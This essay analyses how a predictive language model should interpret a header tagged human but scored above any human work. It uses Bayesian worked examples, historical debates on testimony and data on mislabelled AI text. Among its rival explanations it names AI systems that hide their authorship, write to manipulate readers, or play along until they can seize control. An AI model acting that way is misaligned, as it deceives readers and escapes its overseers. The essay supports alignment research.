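# How a predictor explains text tagged as human but better than any human has written

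## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model learns to continue text by training on many documents. Some developers put a short header before each one, listing details such as its web address, subject or quality grade, and the model learns how documents with different headers differ. After training, a user can write their own header and have the model write the document that follows.

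Suppose a developer has trained a model this way, with headers that give each document's author (human or AI) and its quality score from 0 to 100. The best human document in the training data scored 99.9. A user types "author: human, quality: 99.99", adds the title of a proof of an open conjecture, and lets the model continue.

That header includes a score because the user wants better mathematics than people have produced, and a model that imitates its training data will mostly produce ordinary mathematics. It includes the word "human" for safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long study of how to get useful work out of such models without disaster, argues that text by humans, even very unusual ones, is probably fairly safe to imitate. The authors think text by AI systems is not, because an advanced AI might have its own goals and write to manipulate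 its readers. So their basic proposal is to have the model predict the most useful *human* output.

No training document had both the tag "human" and a quality score above every human document in training. We call this combination the conjunction. What the model should write under it depends on how such a document could have come to exist, and there are several quite different possibilities.

### Predictors and cameras

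Here, a predictor is a model whose only objective is to output the most probable continuation of the text it is given. Hubinger and colleagues add that it picks each output as the best prediction at that point, and does not choose early words to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model writes a good proof under a given title only if a good proof is the most probable text to follow that title.

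Conditioning means giving a predictor an observation and sampling what it expects to follow. Hubinger and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-3.5. Under the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want of them), the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is roughly what a real article with that title would contain. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, ARC being a research group in the field, and the model announced a full solution and began to outline it. The extra words made a different sort of document likely. Whether the result was the model's best attempt at a solution, or just its guess at how a document claiming one would read, they could not tell. (This model had also had further training after its first stage, so it is an imperfect stand-in for a pure predictor.)

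A predictor conditioned on a future event should update its picture of the past too. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, for example, the treasure was very likely there yesterday. How the predictor updates depends on what other information it has. In Hubinger's example, a model that observes him leaving the San Francisco Bay Area might infer that he is going home to his family if it has little information about him, or that there was an earthquake if it has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area. Similarly, two predictors with different information can draw different conclusions from a strange header, and both conclusions can be reasonable.

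Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean the process that turns the world into training data. The term comes from a thought experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which a predictor learns from footage of a vault with a diamond in it. If a thief takes the diamond and places a screen showing it in front of the lens, the footage looks the same, so a forecast of the footage cannot show whether the diamond is still there. For a language model, the camera involves more steps. People and machines write things, some of it reaches the internet, a crawler collects part of that, filters remove much of what was collected, and software splits the rest into tokens, the word fragments that the model reads.

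When documents carry headers, the labelling is also part of the camera. An authorship tag is metadata stating whether a human or an AI wrote the document. The person or program that added the tag can be wrong or dishonest. A quality score is a number that a rater or classifier gave the document, and it can differ from the document's true quality. For example, a proof with a fatal gap on page 30 gets a high score if the rater missed the gap.

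Hubinger and colleagues call requests of this kind observation conditionals, because a user can condition on what the camera shows but not directly on the fact behind it. They apply this to metadata too. A web address in a header is better evidence of where an article appeared than a newspaper's name in the text, but it is still only an observation, which someone could have faked or got wrong. So typing "author: human" gives the predictor a document with that label, which could be there even if the author isn't human.

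Another oddity is that the user's header is false, since nobody has written the document it describes. Hubinger and colleagues think this should do no harm as long as false metadata never appeared in training. Ideally, the model has learned a camera pointed at the process that collected its training data, which doesn't include people typing prompts. They concede that this could fail if the model has instead learned to predict any text that resembles its training data, wherever it comes from.

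### How tags get into pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, when it learns from raw text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added quality tags at this stage on a small scale, using models with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 3.32 billion tokens of text. In separate experiments, a scoring program rated each sentence or line for offensive language, personal information, or breaches of a style guide for Python code. The researchers put a "good" marker before each segment whose score met a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. They then trained the model on all of the text in the usual way, and started it with the "good" marker when generating text. This method is called conditional training. In the offensive-language experiment, the average toxicity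 score of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining.

That is a large effect from a very crude tag. A request for "good" text is also easier to meet than the conjunction, because the model had trained on many segments preceded by the "good" marker. The tag has only two values, so the user can't use it to ask for something better than the best.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on a collection of educational web pages, with different kinds of metadata in front of each page. One kind was a numerical quality score. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 410,000 web samples from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a simple regression trained on those grades produced the scores. Scores rounded to a whole number, which left three levels after filtering, did not speed up training. With scores at least ten times finer,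 the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test results of an untagged model after 100 billion.

So a network can learn from small differences in a written number. But the tests left the header empty, so the speed-up is evidence about what the models learned from their data, not about what they would write if a user asked for a very high score. The number is also a regression's estimate of the rating one model would give a page for how educational it is, which is different from a mathematician's verdict on a proof.

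Larger models are now trained with headers too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model with 196 billion parameters, describes putting a readable string before each training example that states its content type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict both the header and the text, and after that only the text. When Fan and colleagues put metadata first, they never trained the model to predict it. This difference matters for the conjunction because a model trained to predict headers learns directly which entries occur together and how often, while a model without that training can learn this only indirectly, if at all. Hubinger and colleagues pass on a suggestion from Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds to put the metadata at random points inside documents. Anyone could then stop the model partway through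 a text, insert the marker that opens a header, and read the model's prediction of where and when the text was written.

There is some evidence that an invented header works. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on documents preceded by their web addresses, then made up a suitable address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions. Adding these addresses raised the average score over ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2. For a model trained without addresses, the average barely changed, from 55.7 to 55.8. The half-point gain is small, and each experiment used only one training run.

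None of these four schemes includes an authorship tag. The header in the opening example therefore combines a quality score, which developers already use, with an authorship tag, which is still hypothetical in this setting.

### A very strong game of chess

Hubinger and colleagues use an example from chess to explain why quality bears on authorship. An exceptionally strong game in 1990 was most likely played by exceptional humans, while a strong enough game in 2022 was almost certainly played by a machine. Even if the moves were the same, a predictor that knows the year should draw opposite conclusions about who played them, because the set of players who could have produced them had changed.

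Suppose the record of the game also has an authorship tag with the value "human". In 1990 the predictor would learn almost nothing from the tag, since it would have assumed human players anyway. In 2022 the tag is evidence for a person, but the strength of the game is evidence for a machine. Either the tag is wrong, the score overstates how good the game was, or a person played better chess than anyone thought people could. Text tagged as human but better than any human has written raises the same conflict. The state of the particular field matters more than the date, because a predictor can be in the position of 1990 for one kind of document and of 2022 for another.

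Hubinger and colleagues expect predictors to become more likely to attribute text to AI authors, for two reasons. AI systems write a rising share of what is on the internet, so a document of any quality is more likely to have an AI author. And as the systems improve, high quality becomes evidence of an AI author. The second reason applies most strongly to the best text, which by definition includes text tagged as human but better than any human has written.

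### The rival explanations

From here on, an explanation means a hypothesis about how a document with these tags came to exist. An earlier forum post, *Conditioning Generative Models*, gives an example of rival explanations. Its prompt begins with Alice introducing herself as the world's best alignment researcher, and she then does well on a set of research tasks. Given these results, Alice could be a helpful and very capable researcher, an AI with hostile aims that is playing along until it can seize control, or an overconfident human who happened to succeed at the test.

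For the conjunction the candidates are these:

- An AI wrote the document and somebody, or some program, recorded "human" by mistake (accidental mislabelling).
- A human wrote a document of ordinary or merely very high quality, and the score is too high.
- The document is fiction or parody, and its author made up the credentials along with the rest.
- The header is a prompt that someone typed to get good work out of a model, and no finished document ever stood under it.
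- An AI wrote the document, which carries the human tag because someone, or the AI itself, hid its origin (a concealed AI author).
- A real person wrote it, and it is better than anything people had written before.

These explanations lead to different text. Under the second, the model should write a respectable proof, perhaps with a flaw in it, and under the third it may write a joke. Because the output is a sample, repeated runs of the same header can produce different kinds of document, each with a frequency close to the probability the predictor assigns to the explanation behind it. An explanation's prior is its probability before the predictor processes the tags, its posterior is its probability afterwards, and Bayes' rule is the formula for updating the prior to the posterior.

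### Two questions to keep apart

What should an ideally calibrated predictor infer when a text is tagged as human but scored above anything a human has written? A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 20% of the events to which it gives a 20% chance occur. The question is about evidence, and anyone can work on it with pencil and paper. We check calibration against a record of cases, but there is no record for this combination of tag and score, so the answer has to rest on what the predictor knows about authors, labels and scores in general.

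Only experiments can settle what a trained network does with a combination it never saw. The closest real system to a predictor is a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained as an assistant. Hubinger and colleagues think current models are plausibly well described as predictors, but they also list other possibilities, including a loose collection of heuristics. A network of that sort might treat 99.99 as one more high number and write whatever usually follows 99.9, without inferring anything about authors. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, members of Korbak's team expect models from conditional training to behave predictably as long as the prompts stay close to the pretraining data. A header with a score that no human document ever received is a deliberate departure from that data.

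## How a calibrated predictor weighs the explanations

For an ideal predictor, weighing the explanations comes down to multiplying three numbers for each one. The first is the explanation's prior, or how common documents of that kind are. The second is the chance that a document of that kind has the tag "human". The third is the chance that it has the quality given in the header. In symbols, with E for an explanation:

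posterior of E ∝ P(E) × P(human tag | E) × P(quality | E)

∝ means "is proportional to", and the vertical bar means "given". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products turns it into a probability.

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of an explanation E given a tag T and a quality Q is the probability that all three occur together, divided by the probability that T and Q do. The numerator equals P(E) × P(T | E) × P(Q | E and T). The denominator is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

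The remaining simplification, writing P(Q | E) in place of P(Q | E and T), assumes that the tag has no further bearing on quality once we fix the explanation. That seems about right for accidental mislabelling, since a program that garbles one label in 1,000 probably does so to good and bad documents alike. The assumption is less safe for a concealed AI author, because someone who passes off AI text as human may pick out the best of it. If so, the third number has to be the chance of that quality among concealed AI documents.

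The explanations tend to be unlikely for different reasons. An exceptional human's document would almost certainly get the tag "human", but very few humans write anything that good. An AI might easily write that well, but its documents rarely get the tag. The third explanation, that the score is too high, depends on the chance that a rater gives such a score to an ordinary document.

Hubinger and colleagues model a predictor as doing something like this. It has internal states that represent aspects of the world, and it works backwards from an observation to the states most likely to have produced it. A real network could behave this way without explicitly multiplying anything.

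### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the quality of human documents is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The quality of AI documents is normally distributed with a mean of 2 and the same standard deviation, so the average AI document is better than about 98% of human ones. Humans wrote 70% of all documents and AI systems wrote 30%. Every human document is tagged "human". So are 1 in 1,000 AI documents by accident, and another 1 in 10,000 because someone concealed that an AI wrote them. Assume also that the scores are accurate and there is no fiction, which leaves three explanations.

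Suppose that out of 10 billion documents, humans wrote 7 billion and AI systems wrote 3 billion. Of the AI documents, 3 million are tagged "human" by accident and 300,000 because someone concealed their origin. That makes 3.3 million AI documents among the roughly 7 billion tagged "human", or about 1 in 2,100. The tag is therefore correct 99.95% of the time, which is excellent by ordinary standards.

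Now keep only the documents with a quality above 4. We need the tail of each group, meaning the share of its documents that exceed a given high quality. For humans, the tail above 4 is 0.00317%, and 7 billion times that is about 222,000 documents. For AI systems, 4 is only two standard deviations above the mean, so the tail is 2.28%, and 3.3 million times that is about 75,000. The probability of a human author is therefore 222,000 out of 297,000, or 75%. The same steps give the other two rows:

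| Quality above | Human author | AI, tagged by accident | AI, origin concealed | Probability of a human author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 222,000 | 68,000 | 6,800 | 75% |
| 5 | 2,010 | 4,050 | 405 | 31% |
| 6 | 7 | 95 | 10 | 6% |

So the human tag is almost never wrong overall, but it is wrong 94% of the time above quality 6. The same fraction of AI documents is mislabelled at every quality, but human documents become rare faster than AI documents as quality rises. Between the first row and the last, the number of human documents falls by a factor of about 32,000, while the number of mislabelled AI documents falls by a factor of about 720.

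The tag is still strong evidence because it multiplies the odds of a human author by about 900 at every quality. Without it, the probability of a human author would be 0.3% for quality above 4 and less than 0.01% for quality above 6. Above a certain quality, though, the tag does not outweigh the evidence that the quality provides against a human author.

The crossover point is the quality at which an AI author becomes more probable than a human one despite the human tag. Among documents with that tag, human authors outnumber AI authors by 2,121 to 1 (0.7 / (0.3 × 0.0011)), so the two are equally probable where the AI tail is 2,121 times as large as the human tail. That ratio is 1,828 at a quality of 4.5 and 2,207 at 4.6, which puts the crossover point just under 4.6. If the header gives an exact quality instead of a minimum, we compare the heights of the two curves at that quality instead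 of their tails. The ratio of the heights at quality q is e^(2q−2), which reaches 2,121 at 4.83, so the crossover point is then 4.83.

A request for something better than every human document in training falls further beyond the crossover point as the number of those documents grows, so the predictor should give a lower probability to a human author. In this example, the best of a million human documents would have a quality of about 4.75, and a request for something better would have a 42% chance of a human author. With a billion documents, the best would have a quality of about 6, and the chance would fall to 6%.

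### Why a low probability refutes nothing

In the worked example, only about one human document in a billion has a quality above 6. That rarity alone doesn't justify rejecting the human explanation. If the example had no AI authors, a document above 6 would be just as rare, and its author would certainly be human.

Mislabelling is improbable too. If we pick a document at random from the original 10 billion, the chance that it is an AI document with the human tag and a quality above 6 is about 1 in 100 million. The chance that it is a human document with a quality above 6 is about 1 in 1.4 billion. Both chances are tiny, but their ratio is what matters, and the first is about 15 times the second. An explanation becomes less probable only when a rival predicts the observation better.

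Eighteenth-century philosophers argued about this in connection with miracles. In "Of Miracles" (1748), David Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if the testimony's falsehood would be more miraculous than the event itself. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), translates this into probabilities and finds it nearly trivial, because it requires only that the miracle be more probable than not after we hear the witness. Hume also made the more substantial claim that the more unusual an event is, the weaker the evidence a report of it provides.

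Richard Price, who had arranged the publication of Thomas Bayes's essay on probability after Bayes's death, replied that we rightly believe reports of very improbable events all the time. Any particular lottery result is extremely improbable beforehand, yet an ordinary report is enough to convince us of it. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times out of three and prints mostly unusual events. A reader who rejected nine of these reports because the events were improbable would, on average, reject six true ones.

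The French mathematician Laplace worked through the lottery in 1814, in a text that Earman reprints. There are 1,000 tickets, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that number 79 came up. The chance that 79 comes up and he reports it correctly is 1/1,000 × 9/10, or 9 in 10,000. For a false report of 79, another number has to come up (999/1,000), he has to be wrong (1/10), and he has to choose 79 from the 999 wrong numbers (1/999). The chance of all three is 1 in 10,000. So the probability that 79 came up is 90%, and it would still be 90% with a million tickets. Price is right about this case, because adding tickets makes true and false reports of 79 less probable by the same proportion.

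But Price thought the same held for an honest witness to any event, as long as the senses could judge it equally well. One of his examples is a black ball drawn in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Bayes' rule gives a different answer if the witness mistakes either colour for the other one time in ten. The probability of a true report of black is 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009, and that of a false one is 0.99 × 0.1, or 0.099. So when the witness reports black, the ball is black only one time in 12. Every mistake about a white ball leads to the same report, "black", rather than to one of hundreds of wrong answers. Earman concludes that Hume's claim holds in cases like the balls and fails in cases like the lottery, and that a reported miracle's details determine which it resembles.

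The authorship tag resembles the balls. It has only two values, so every mistake about an AI document produces the tag "human".

Price's newspaper example also depends on which events the newspaper's record covers. The newspaper was right about two in three unusual events, so a reader can fairly apply that rate to the next unusual event. The tag in the worked example is right 99.95% of the time across documents of all qualities, nearly all of them ordinary, but only 6% of the time on documents with quality above 6.

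A witness's motives also affect how believable a report is. Price observed that we would readily believe that number 1,500 was the first drawn in a lottery but would hesitate over number 1, although the two are equally probable. Number 1 is striking, so someone might make it up. Laplace quantified this suspicion. If his witness has a bet on 79 and names it in one out of every nine lies, the probability that 79 was drawn drops from 90% to 7.5%. He also considered a witness who wants to announce the highest number in the urn and picks it in half of his lies. With 1,000 numbers and one lie in ten, his formula puts the probability that the announcement is true below 2%. Someone with something to sell might similarly invent a quality score above that of every human document.

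It is disputed whether Hume deserves Earman's criticism, which Millican (2013) calls "abusive and merciless" in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, but the calculations hold either way.

### Two ordinary reports that make an extraordinary pair

It is strange for a document to have both a "human" tag and an extremely high score. The tag alone is ordinary, and the score alone may be too in a field where AI systems write very well. Laplace discussed a similar case, in which one witness reports seeing a man dead two weeks ago and another reports seeing him alive yesterday. We would normally believe either witness alone.

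Laplace gave a numerical example with two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black ones. Someone draws a ball from one urn, puts it into the other, and then draws a ball from there. One witness reports that the first ball was white, and another that the second was white. Each is right nine times out of ten. For both to be right, a white ball must have gone in among the million black ones and then been the next ball drawn. Laplace calculated the probability that both are right as 81 in 18,000,082, or about 1 in 220,000. If the second witness had been watching a separate pair of urns, that probability would have been 81%.

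One of the two witnesses is therefore almost certainly wrong, and because they are equally reliable, it is equally likely to be either. But if the first witness were wrong only one time in 1,000, the second would be the one who was wrong in about 111 cases out of 112.

When text is tagged as human but scored above anything a human has written, the tag and the score correspond to the two witnesses. The worked example assumed that the score was accurate, so any error had to be in the tag. But raters make mistakes. If they overrate documents more often than labellers tag AI text as human, the predictor should give the score less weight than the tag and predict a human document of ordinary quality.

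### Explaining away

When an observation has two possible causes, evidence for one makes the other less likely, even if the two were unrelated before the observation. Statisticians call this explaining away.

Suppose the labelling program broke down one day and tagged every document "human". If the predictor has only a document's date, the breakdown is irrelevant to whether a person wrote it. But suppose the predictor also has the document's "human" tag and a quality above 4. Without news of the breakdown, the probability of a human author is 75%, because a human author is the most likely reason for the tag. News of the breakdown lowers the probability to 0.3%, because the breakdown alone is enough to produce the tag.

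But if the predictor also has a recording of a mathematician developing the proof at a blackboard over several months, a human author becomes more probable and a labelling mistake less probable.

A predictor treats the entries in a header as evidence about one document, not as separate instructions. So "human" and "99.99" don't independently settle the author and the quality, because each changes what the predictor should infer from the other.

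### When more agreement proves less

A user who worries that a single tag is too weak might add more evidence of a human author, such as a name, a university and a short biography. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that adding evidence that all points the same way can stop strengthening a case, or even weaken it, if there is a small chance that something has gone wrong with all of the evidence at once.

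One of their cases is a police line-up. Based on an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. Before any witness looks at the line-up, the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are seriously biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

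If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94%, when the first three witnesses all pick the suspect. It falls to about 88% with five unanimous witnesses and about 59% with ten. Gunn and colleagues find that ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three even when only one line-up in 10,000 is biased.

Witnesses are unreliable, so a long run of agreement is surprising. The chance that ten witnesses out of ten pick a guilty suspect is about 0.14% in a fair line-up, compared with 35% in a biased one. Each new witness who agrees makes a biased line-up more probable relative to a fair one, and in a biased line-up the witnesses' choices are no evidence of guilt. This is a case of explaining away, since the bias accounts for the agreement without a guilty suspect.

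The exact percentages depend on convenient assumptions. The model includes only fair and badly biased line-ups, though Gunn and colleagues point out that real bias comes in degrees. They also chose the 90% figure themselves. The general result requires only a failure that produces agreement more reliably than the truth does.

For a header, concealment plays the role of the biased line-up. Suppose we add a second entry that also identifies the author as human, and its accidental errors are independent of the first entry's. The chance that an AI document gets both by accident falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. But anyone hiding the origin of an AI document would fill in both entries, so the chance of concealment stays at 1 in 10,000. In the worked example, the probability of a human author above 6 was 6%, and the second entry raises it to about 42%. More entries after that would leave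 it at about 42%, because concealment accounts for nearly all of the remaining AI documents.

### The quantities that decide the result

If the scores are accurate, five quantities determine whether a human or an AI probably wrote the document. We can compare their effects by changing one at a time in the worked example, where the crossover point starts at about 4.6.

- **The AI share.** If AI systems write 50% of documents instead of 30%, the crossover point falls to 4.1.
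- **The rate of accidental mislabelling.** Cutting it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the crossover point to 5.5.
- **The rate of concealment.** Cutting it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 has almost no effect, because accidents are so much more common to begin with.
- **The AI tail.** If the average AI document has a quality of 1 instead of 2, the crossover point rises to 8.
- **The human tail.** If the standard deviation of human quality is 1.5 instead of 1, there is no crossover point at all, and the probability of a human author above 6 goes from 6% to 99.95%.

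So a tenfold mistake about the error rates moves the crossover point by about one unit, while a modest mistake about either tail can move it by several units or remove it. The tails are also harder to measure. A developer can estimate the AI share and the rate of accidents by checking a sample of documents, but has no sample of human work better than the best humans have done.

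## Errors in the authorship tag and the quality score

In the worked example, one AI document in 1,000 had the human tag by accident, and every quality score was correct. Real labels are often much less accurate. An error in either the tag or the score could produce the combination of a human tag and a better-than-human score without deception, and without any person writing better than people have before.

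Accidental mislabelling of the authorship tag is a likely explanation if AI systems write a large share of documents, those documents often get the human tag, and AI text of the requested kind is very good. There is now some evidence on each of these conditions.

### How much text AI systems write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages dating from January 2019 to August 2026 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. They ran AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the detectors' mistakes, which they estimated from texts of known origin and from pages older than modern chatbots. By their estimate, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025,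 and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The correction is probably imperfect. Very little AI text can have existed in 2019, but the corrected AI share for that year is still between 0.8% and 4.9%, depending on how well connected the site is.

The 24% also covers all pages online, including old ones, so the share among new pages must be higher, though how much higher is unclear. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of AI text, cites 74% for new pages in 2025. That figure comes from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, and it counts any page with some AI content. Visokay and colleagues mention another analysis, by the firm Graphite, in which the AI share of new English articles rose sharply and then stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026.

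For most headers, an average over the whole web is the wrong prior. In August 2026, the AI share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .edu and .gov sites. The right prior is the AI share among documents like the one in the header, after the developer's filtering.

This varies widely among newspapers. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% of the articles, 5.2% as fully AI-generated and the rest as mixed. Among articles from papers with a circulation above 100,000, it flagged 1.7%.

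### How often text labelled human comes from an AI

Almost no document comes with a reliable authorship tag. A developer who wanted tags would have to infer them from other evidence, such as a byline, a rule the author was supposed to follow, or the name of the dataset.

A byline is poor evidence that a human wrote the text. Russell and colleagues checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven. If that holds for all the flagged articles, about 9% of the articles with no disclosure contain AI text, compared with 0.05% in the worked example. Many of these omissions may be innocent, since 186 of the 200 newspapers had no public policy on AI. If a writer hid the AI's role on purpose, the case belongs under a concealed AI author instead.

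Rules against using language models don't work very well either. In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML banned some of its reviewers from using language models, so a developer could reasonably tag all of their reviews "human". Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed reviewers anonymously afterwards, and 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a language model anyway. A detector rated only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written. Neither number gives the tag's exact error rate, because some reviewers may have used a model only to understand the paper, and detectors often flag human reviews that a model has only polished.

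The conference caught far fewer people than the survey suggests were breaking the rule. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them, about 2% of all its reviewers, had violated its policies. The detector company Pangram estimated that AI had fully written about 21% of the 2026 reviews at another conference, ICLR. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) reports this estimate and notes that it was not peer reviewed.

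The problem also affects text that researchers pay people to write. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model.

Even datasets built to tell human and AI text apart contain doubtful labels. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) combined 24 public datasets containing 11,689 supposedly human documents. For one test they needed documents that people had certainly written, so they set aside 2,002 (17%), mainly because machine translation might have been involved. They also mention old web pages to which someone had later added an AI-written summary. Most of the 2,002 may be fine, since the researchers excluded everything that wasn't in English. Of the remaining 9,687 documents,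 one detector flagged none as AI-written and another flagged one. So a careful developer can probably get the error rate well below 1 in 1,000 by discarding many documents.

Suppose that in the worked example AI systems still write 30% of documents, but 96.5% of those documents have the human tag, as with the flagged newspaper articles. The crossover point for an exact quality then falls from 4.83 to 1.44. About one human document in 13 is better than that, so a request for something better than every human document would be far beyond the crossover point.

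People can disagree about the right label for the most admired documents. In May 2026 readers accused the eventual overall winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI, but the accusation ended without a finding of misconduct. In October the Caine Prize for African Writing began reviewing its winning story after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the review had not concluded when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

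### Where AI text is good enough for the mistake to matter

Label errors produce the conjunction only if some of the mislabelled text is outstanding. In late 2026 that depends heavily on the field.

Mathematics is probably the strongest case. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reports that they include a claimed proof, for one class of geometric objects, of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so the number of manuscripts overstates how much new mathematics is certain. Even if only the formally checked part is correct, an impressive new proof is now decent evidence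 of an AI author, much as a very strong game of chess was in 2022.

Persuasion may be similar. In a 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

There is less reason to expect this of literary prose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, call language models' writing "rather pedestrian" and full of clichés and unnecessary exposition. They studied models that are now old, and newer ones may well write better. Accuracy is also a problem in news, where Russell and colleagues found that articles a detector flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times as likely to contain made-up claims as those it labelled human.

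If AI text is worse than human text on average and no more variable, high quality is evidence *for* a human author. If we change the average quality of AI documents in the worked example from 2 to −1, there is no crossover point at high quality, and the better the document, the more certain the predictor should be that a person wrote it. Accidental mislabelling is therefore a weak explanation for a brilliant novel, though it is a strong one for a brilliant proof.

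The worked example assumed that labelling errors are equally common at every quality, but even in mathematics, the best AI documents may get the wrong tag less often than others. OpenAI's manuscripts appeared under OpenAI's name, so a labelling program is unlikely to tag them "human". It is much more likely to mislabel a dull AI-written page on a small business's website. If the best AI work is labelled most accurately, the error rate across all AI documents overstates how often outstanding AI work is tagged "human". None of the measurements above breaks down errors by quality, so it is hard to say by how much.

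### When the score is wrong

The other possibility is that a person did write the document and the rater overrated it. Even rare mistakes can make this the most likely explanation. Above a quality of 6, the worked example had 7 human documents and 105 AI documents with the human tag. Suppose the rater also mistakenly gives a score above 6 to one ordinary document in 10 million. Of the 7 billion human documents, 700 would get such a score. The predictor should then put 86% on an overrated ordinary human document, 13% on an AI author and less than 1% on an exceptional human.

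An error in the score remains the most likely explanation unless such mistakes are rarer than about one in 60 million. It is hard to believe any human rater is that reliable. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a flaw experimenters had planted. In 2021 another conference, NeurIPS, had separate committees review the same papers. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), the results depended a lot on which reviewers a paper got.

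An automatic rater may be no better. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 4,729 judgments, each picking the better written of two texts. Most came from experts and the rest were crowdsourced. Leading language models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, agreed with these judgments about as often as chance. A model trained specifically for the task agreed 74% of the time.

How much a very high score tells us about a document's true quality depends on the size of the errors, but even more on how quickly large errors become rare. Let V be the true quality and X the error, so the score is V + X, and assume V and X are independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses what happens to the expected quality of documents with a score of at least t as t grows without limit. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people select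 for high values of it.)

If the errors have a very light tail, a high score stays informative. The exact condition is that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows, and that quality has no upper limit. Expected quality then grows without limit as the score rises. Pick any quality c. A document worse than c needs an error above t − c to reach the score t, while a document better than c + 1 can reach it with an error one point smaller. Documents better than c + 1 may be very rare, but they are rarer by a fixed factor, and the advantage of needing one point less error eventually outweighs that factor because it grows without limit as t rises. Almost every document with a high enough score is therefore better than c, however large c is.

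If the errors have a heavier tail than quality does, the score ends up reflecting almost nothing except error. This result has three conditions:

- Quality has a finite average.
- The errors are subexponential, which means that the chance of two independent errors adding up to more than t approaches twice the chance that a single error exceeds t. In other words, a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error.
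- The tail of quality is lighter than the tail of the errors by a large enough margin: for some power p greater than 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows.

The expected quality of documents that score at least t then approaches the average quality of all documents as t increases, so selecting for an extremely high score does no better than picking documents at random.

In a small example, quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three raters make different kinds of error, all centred on 0. The first rater's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The second's follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, so each extra point of error is 2.7 times rarer. The third's follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the error. The table gives a document's expected quality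 for a particular score.

| Score | Normal errors | Exponential tails | Power-law tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the errors in the score are normally distributed, a user who asks for a higher score gets a better document. If the errors have exponential tails, which meet neither set of conditions, raising the requested score from 3 to 20 doesn't improve the document. If they have power-law tails, raising it makes the document worse, because a score of 20 is almost certainly the result of a large error and the document could be of any quality.

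All three raters would look about equally good in an ordinary check, because their median error sizes are 0.67, 0.69 and 0.76. To tell them apart, a developer would have to look at their rare, enormous mistakes, and a small sample might not contain any.

These results don't transfer directly to a header with scores from 0 to 100, because those scores can't grow without limit. In practice, the result depends on whether documents that deserve a 99.99 are more common than documents given that score by mistake. If the score is meant for text better than any human has written, there may be no documents that deserve it, but some almost certainly receive it by mistake. If errors are more common, combining the human tag with that score produces ordinary human writing, which is harmless but doesn't help someone who wanted a proof.

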